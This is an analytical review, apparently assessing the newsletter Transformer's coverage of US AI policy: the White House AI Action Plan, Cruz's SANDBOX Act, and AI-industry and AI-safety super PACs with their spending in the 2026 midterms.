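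On chips, Hashim was pleased to see "location verification features", which would let officials check that advanced chips had not ended up in a country such as China. But the White House proposed only to "explore" them. The same issue quoted Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, attacking the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again. Hashim should therefore have been more suspicious in his lead of the plan's support for export controls.

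He made a small mistake in summarizing the biosecurity section when he wrote that institutions receiving federal funds would need "robust nucleic acid sequence screening". Under the plan, companies that make DNA to order would do the screening, checking both the sequence and the customer, and institutions with federal research money would have to buy only from companies that do this. He also left out the best part, a call for enforcement instead of letting institutions vouch for themselves.

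Hashim's main reservations were accurate. The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence, and Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called it a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control. Companies still did not have to test their models. The research programmes came with no budget, so Hashim thought they might be "little more than lip service".

### The line about the states

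The most important omission concerns state law. Hashim was relieved that the plan contained no moratorium, then noted that it tells agencies to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money. He left out the rest of the sentence, which tells them to "limit funding" if a state's rules might make that money less effective. The next item in the plan asks the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. The White House said it would respect "prudent" state laws but did not define "prudent". Together these lines look much like the idea behind Cruz's version of the moratorium, which used broadband money as leverage.

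Later in the same issue, Hashim reported that Governor Newsom had signalled he would resist any attempt to withhold funds over California's AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president Hashim had quoted calling the plan "cautiously promising", warned that the funding provision might alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. In December 2025, within five months of Hashim mentioning the provision almost as an afterthought, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's AI laws.

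Hashim wrote that almost everyone he had spoken to was pleasantly surprised by the plan. But his four named sources all came from the safety or oversight side, and had reason to notice the provisions on safety research and biosecurity. People with other concerns were more critical. Transformer noted in its policy list that Marjorie Taylor Greene had criticised the plan for ignoring how much water data centres use. That week a coalition of labor, consumer and environmental groups published a rival *People's AI Action Plan* and accused the White House of letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules.

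Plenty in the text supported them. The White House wanted to exempt many data centre projects from environmental review and to loosen rules made under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. It also wanted to reopen the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders if they burdened AI innovation, and to remove misinformation and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. Hashim mentioned permits for data centres only in passing and left out the rest. His verdict holds for people who care mainly about extreme risks, but it was too kind to the plan as a whole.

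Progress on the provisions he praised is harder to measure. CAISI acted quickly on the part about China, publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025 that covered their security flaws and their repetition of Communist Party narratives. But the White House set no dates or budgets for the interpretability programme, chip location or DNA screening, so there are no milestones to hold it to. Hashim was right that much of the plan's value would depend on details nobody had yet seen.

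### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Transformer's 12 September issue gave a better account of a shorter text, Ted Cruz's bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. A company would describe the risks of a waiver and how it would reduce them. The relevant agency would then decide, but the head of the White House's science office could overrule a refusal. Waivers would last two years and renew by default for up to eight more, which Hashim thought far too long given how fast AI was changing. He liked the requirements to assess risks and report incidents. He also noted that the bill would matter more to companies using AI in healthcare or finance than to frontier developers, because few federal rules applied to frontier models. He added that this "could quickly change". If Congress later passed safety rules for those models, their developers could apply for exemptions from those rules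 too.

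## Campaign money: Leading the Future and other AI super PACs

In American federal elections, a donor can give a candidate only about $7,000, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Gifts to super PACs have no such limit. A donor can also stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4) non-profit that passes the money to a super PAC, because the super PAC's filing lists only the non-profit.

According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, published in late 2025, Leading the Future's main super PAC has two partners, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It also works with a non-profit, Build American AI, which had by then begun sending candidates a questionnaire about AI policy.

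### The launch, and two more committees

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025 with more than $100m. Its backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* that the network would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake America in AI.

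Leading the Future's two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and that they would counter it. The complaint about a patchwork is reasonable, since a company that sells one model nationwide may have to follow many states' rules. There was less evidence of a "vast force" in campaign finance, because the rival super PAC network did not yet exist.

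Meta announced its own super PAC the next day. The company planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on Californian candidates who favoured lighter regulation, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Meta justified the super PAC by saying that the state's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation" (*Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, 2025). Transformer reported in its 12 September issue that NetChoice, a trade association that regularly campaigns against AI rules, was also forming a super PAC.

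The sums announced for Leading the Future kept growing. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140m. Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at more than $75m. The larger figure may include pledges, or money for the non-profit. Most of the traceable money comes from very few people. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25m each, and Brockman and his wife another $25m.

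### What the August article knew and what it guessed

Transformer covered the launch a day later, under a headline accusing the AI industry of embracing crypto's "dirty politics". It was referring to Fairshake, a super PAC network that spent about $135m with its affiliates in 2024 to elect politicians friendly to cryptocurrency. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had run much of the political work at Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main donors, and had joined early conversations about shaping AI policy. Fairshake's advertisements often didn't mention crypto and attacked candidates on whatever else might hurt them.

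All this was well documented, mostly by the Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker, whose reporting Hashim credited. He missed what may be the best link, that Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors. He also missed that at least one backer of the new network, Conway, had objected to how Fairshake used its money, which complicates the link. Moore reported that Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with it in 2024 in a furious email about its $12m of advertisements for the opponent of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio.

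The rest of the article was inference. Hashim wrote that Fairshake "won almost all the races it spent on", that it had probably scared other politicians into going easy on crypto, and that Congress had become "exceedingly pro-crypto" as a result. Fairshake's win rate is weak evidence of its influence. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake spreads fairly small sums across races its candidates will win anyway, which rewards its allies and raises its win rate.

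The expensive races are better evidence. Brown lost in 2024 after Fairshake spent $40m against him, and Katie Porter, a Californian critic of crypto, lost a Senate primary after Fairshake spent $10m against her. Astral Codex Ten argued that the method worked, but conceded that nobody can prove Porter would have won without the spending. Even if the method did work for crypto, Hashim had no evidence yet that voters would respond to AI money in the same way.

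Hashim's tone made the inference sound firmer than it was. He wrote of "obscene amounts of money" and a "grim track record", and printed no reply from the group. He quoted its press release but left out Vlasto and Moffatt's statement, which Quiroz-Gutierrez included the same day. Transformer introduced its right-of-reply policy two weeks later, and its longer article on the network that autumn quoted the statement.

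### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Hashim made a more specific prediction in Transformer's October 2025 article *The AI midterms have already begun*. Two state legislators had just announced runs for Congress: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, a New York transparency bill for AI developers. Hashim expected the industry's super PACs to attack both. He also noted that many AI safety advocates were wealthy and cared a great deal about the issue, and that Bores had raised $1.2m on his first day. The campaigns would test whether supporting AI safety would attract funding for a candidate or lead to a crushing defeat.

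Leading the Future pledged in November to stop Bores and spent more than $8.1m on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards, spent about $15m supporting him, according to Sataua. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gives a lower figure for Public First, roughly $12m out of more than $18m from groups that favour tough rules. Bores came a close second in a field of five. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted to pause the building of data centres.

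Supporters of regulation said the attack had made Bores a contender. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin is not neutral, and $18m of friendly advertising could explain much of the rise even if there was no backlash. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, thought the safety side was making excuses, saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." His criticism was reasonable, because that side had outspent its opponents by about two to one and still lost.

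It is less clear what the industry gained. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher might be worse for the industry. The network did not celebrate, and someone familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Few legislators will be frightened by this attack if they don't expect another.

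Hashim seems to have been wrong about Wiener. In July 2026, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) listed the races Leading the Future had entered and named only Bores as a candidate it had opposed. Hashim had also thought the June primaries would settle both seats, but Wiener still had a hard-fought race in November. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, beat Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, who conceded the day after the vote, according to Torrez and Seldon's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (2026). Nancy Pelosi, who is giving up the seat, had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*.

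### The November midterms

Leading the Future did well in the primaries when it supported candidates. By early July, 25 of the 28 it had backed had won, one had lost and two had not yet had their elections. But it then spent cautiously in the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4m on the general election and had $34m in the bank.

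These are some of the races in which AI money played a part, with Sataua's figures:

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1m against Bores; about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 from Think Big for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); $857,000 from Public First's Republican arm for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
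| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 from Public First's Republican arm for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Graham was the industry's biggest bet in a competitive general election race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

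That was generous to Public First. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, and that Democrats won control of Congress. A Republican with AI money in a bad year for Republicans might well have lost without it. The often-quoted $79m in AI super PAC spending covers both networks, so it doesn't measure what the industry spent to avoid regulation. Shortly before the vote, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put direct spending by pro-AI groups at a little over $29m.

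### Does crypto's method fail for AI?

The day before the New York primary, Kelsey Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that it does (Piper, 2026). Fairshake succeeded, she wrote, because most voters ignore crypto. A politician who gives in to the crypto industry loses few votes, while one who resists may face millions of dollars in attacks. But Americans are starting to care a lot about AI, so a politician who gives in to the AI industry may lose votes, and the industry's money can be used against whoever receives it.

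The South Carolina race fits this well. So do that November's ballot measures on AI data centres, in which voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 cases, and a CNN poll in which more than three-quarters of respondents were worried about AI's growth. Leading the Future's advertisements suggest it knew the danger. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that both networks' advertisements mostly avoided the subject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

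Crypto's method did badly for crypto too, which weakens Piper's contrast. In 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones, by White's count. The crypto industry spent $64m to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. Voters had presumably not become passionate about crypto in two years, so Fairshake may have looked stronger in 2024 than it was, because its biggest target was a Democrat defending a seat in Ohio in a good year for Republicans.

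Super PAC spending is meant to change how legislators behave, so election results may also be the wrong test of it. The industry has one possible success of this kind, in New York. Think Big spent $118,350 against Bores in the first week of its campaign, and soon afterwards Transformer reported that the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker RAISE Act. She later persuaded lawmakers to reduce the penalties and reporting duties, and Leading the Future supported the final law. The changes look like a result of the industry's influence, but they also brought the act closer to SB 53, which Hochul might have wanted anyway.

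The industry has achieved less in Congress. A major crypto bill became law after Fairshake's 2024 campaign, but Republican attempts to override state AI laws had failed several times by July 2026. In August 2025, Hashim quoted Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen as expecting other industries to copy Fairshake. Claypool later told Sledge that the AI companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared the technology. There is fairly good evidence that attacking a prominent supporter of AI safety is expensive and can backfire. There is much weaker evidence on whether the money makes less prominent politicians drop a bill, because they rarely announce it.

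### Public First's anonymous donors

The money on the other side goes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Public First Action said it had raised $80m by the end of June 2026. Anthropic gave it $20m in February on condition that none of the money be spent on federal elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1m of his own to the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

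CNBC found that the two networks both accept some safeguards and differ mainly over whether federal law should replace state laws. Vlasto wants one national framework but denies opposing all state laws. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

Transformer criticised Public First in a 2026 article, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The non-profit had passed at least $5.5m to its super PACs. Since Anthropic's gift could not be used for that, the money must have come from other donors, whom the public could not identify. The article called this "ironic" for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. The condition on Anthropic's gift also limits election spending less than it seems to, because money for the non-profit's educational work frees other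 donations for elections. In the second quarter alone, Public First Action sent nearly $10m to Jobs and Democracy.

The article shows that Transformer was willing to criticise its own side. It said Leading the Future was more open about its donors than Public First, several of whose known donors come from the effective altruism and AI safety circles in which Hashim used to work. It also noted the limits of Leading the Future's openness, such as Perplexity giving $100,000 through a separate entity because government contractors may not spend on elections.

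Transformer used milder language than in August 2025, with nothing like "dirty" or "obscene", and this time it printed a statement from the group and an interview with one of its donors. The new editorial policy probably explains some of the difference, since Transformer had also sought comment for its late-2025 article on Leading the Future's staff, but it doesn't explain the milder language as well.

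The comparison has since become less favorable to Leading the Future. The Intercept found in October 2026 that the network had routed more than $30m through new Delaware corporations, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that a watchdog thinks this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.
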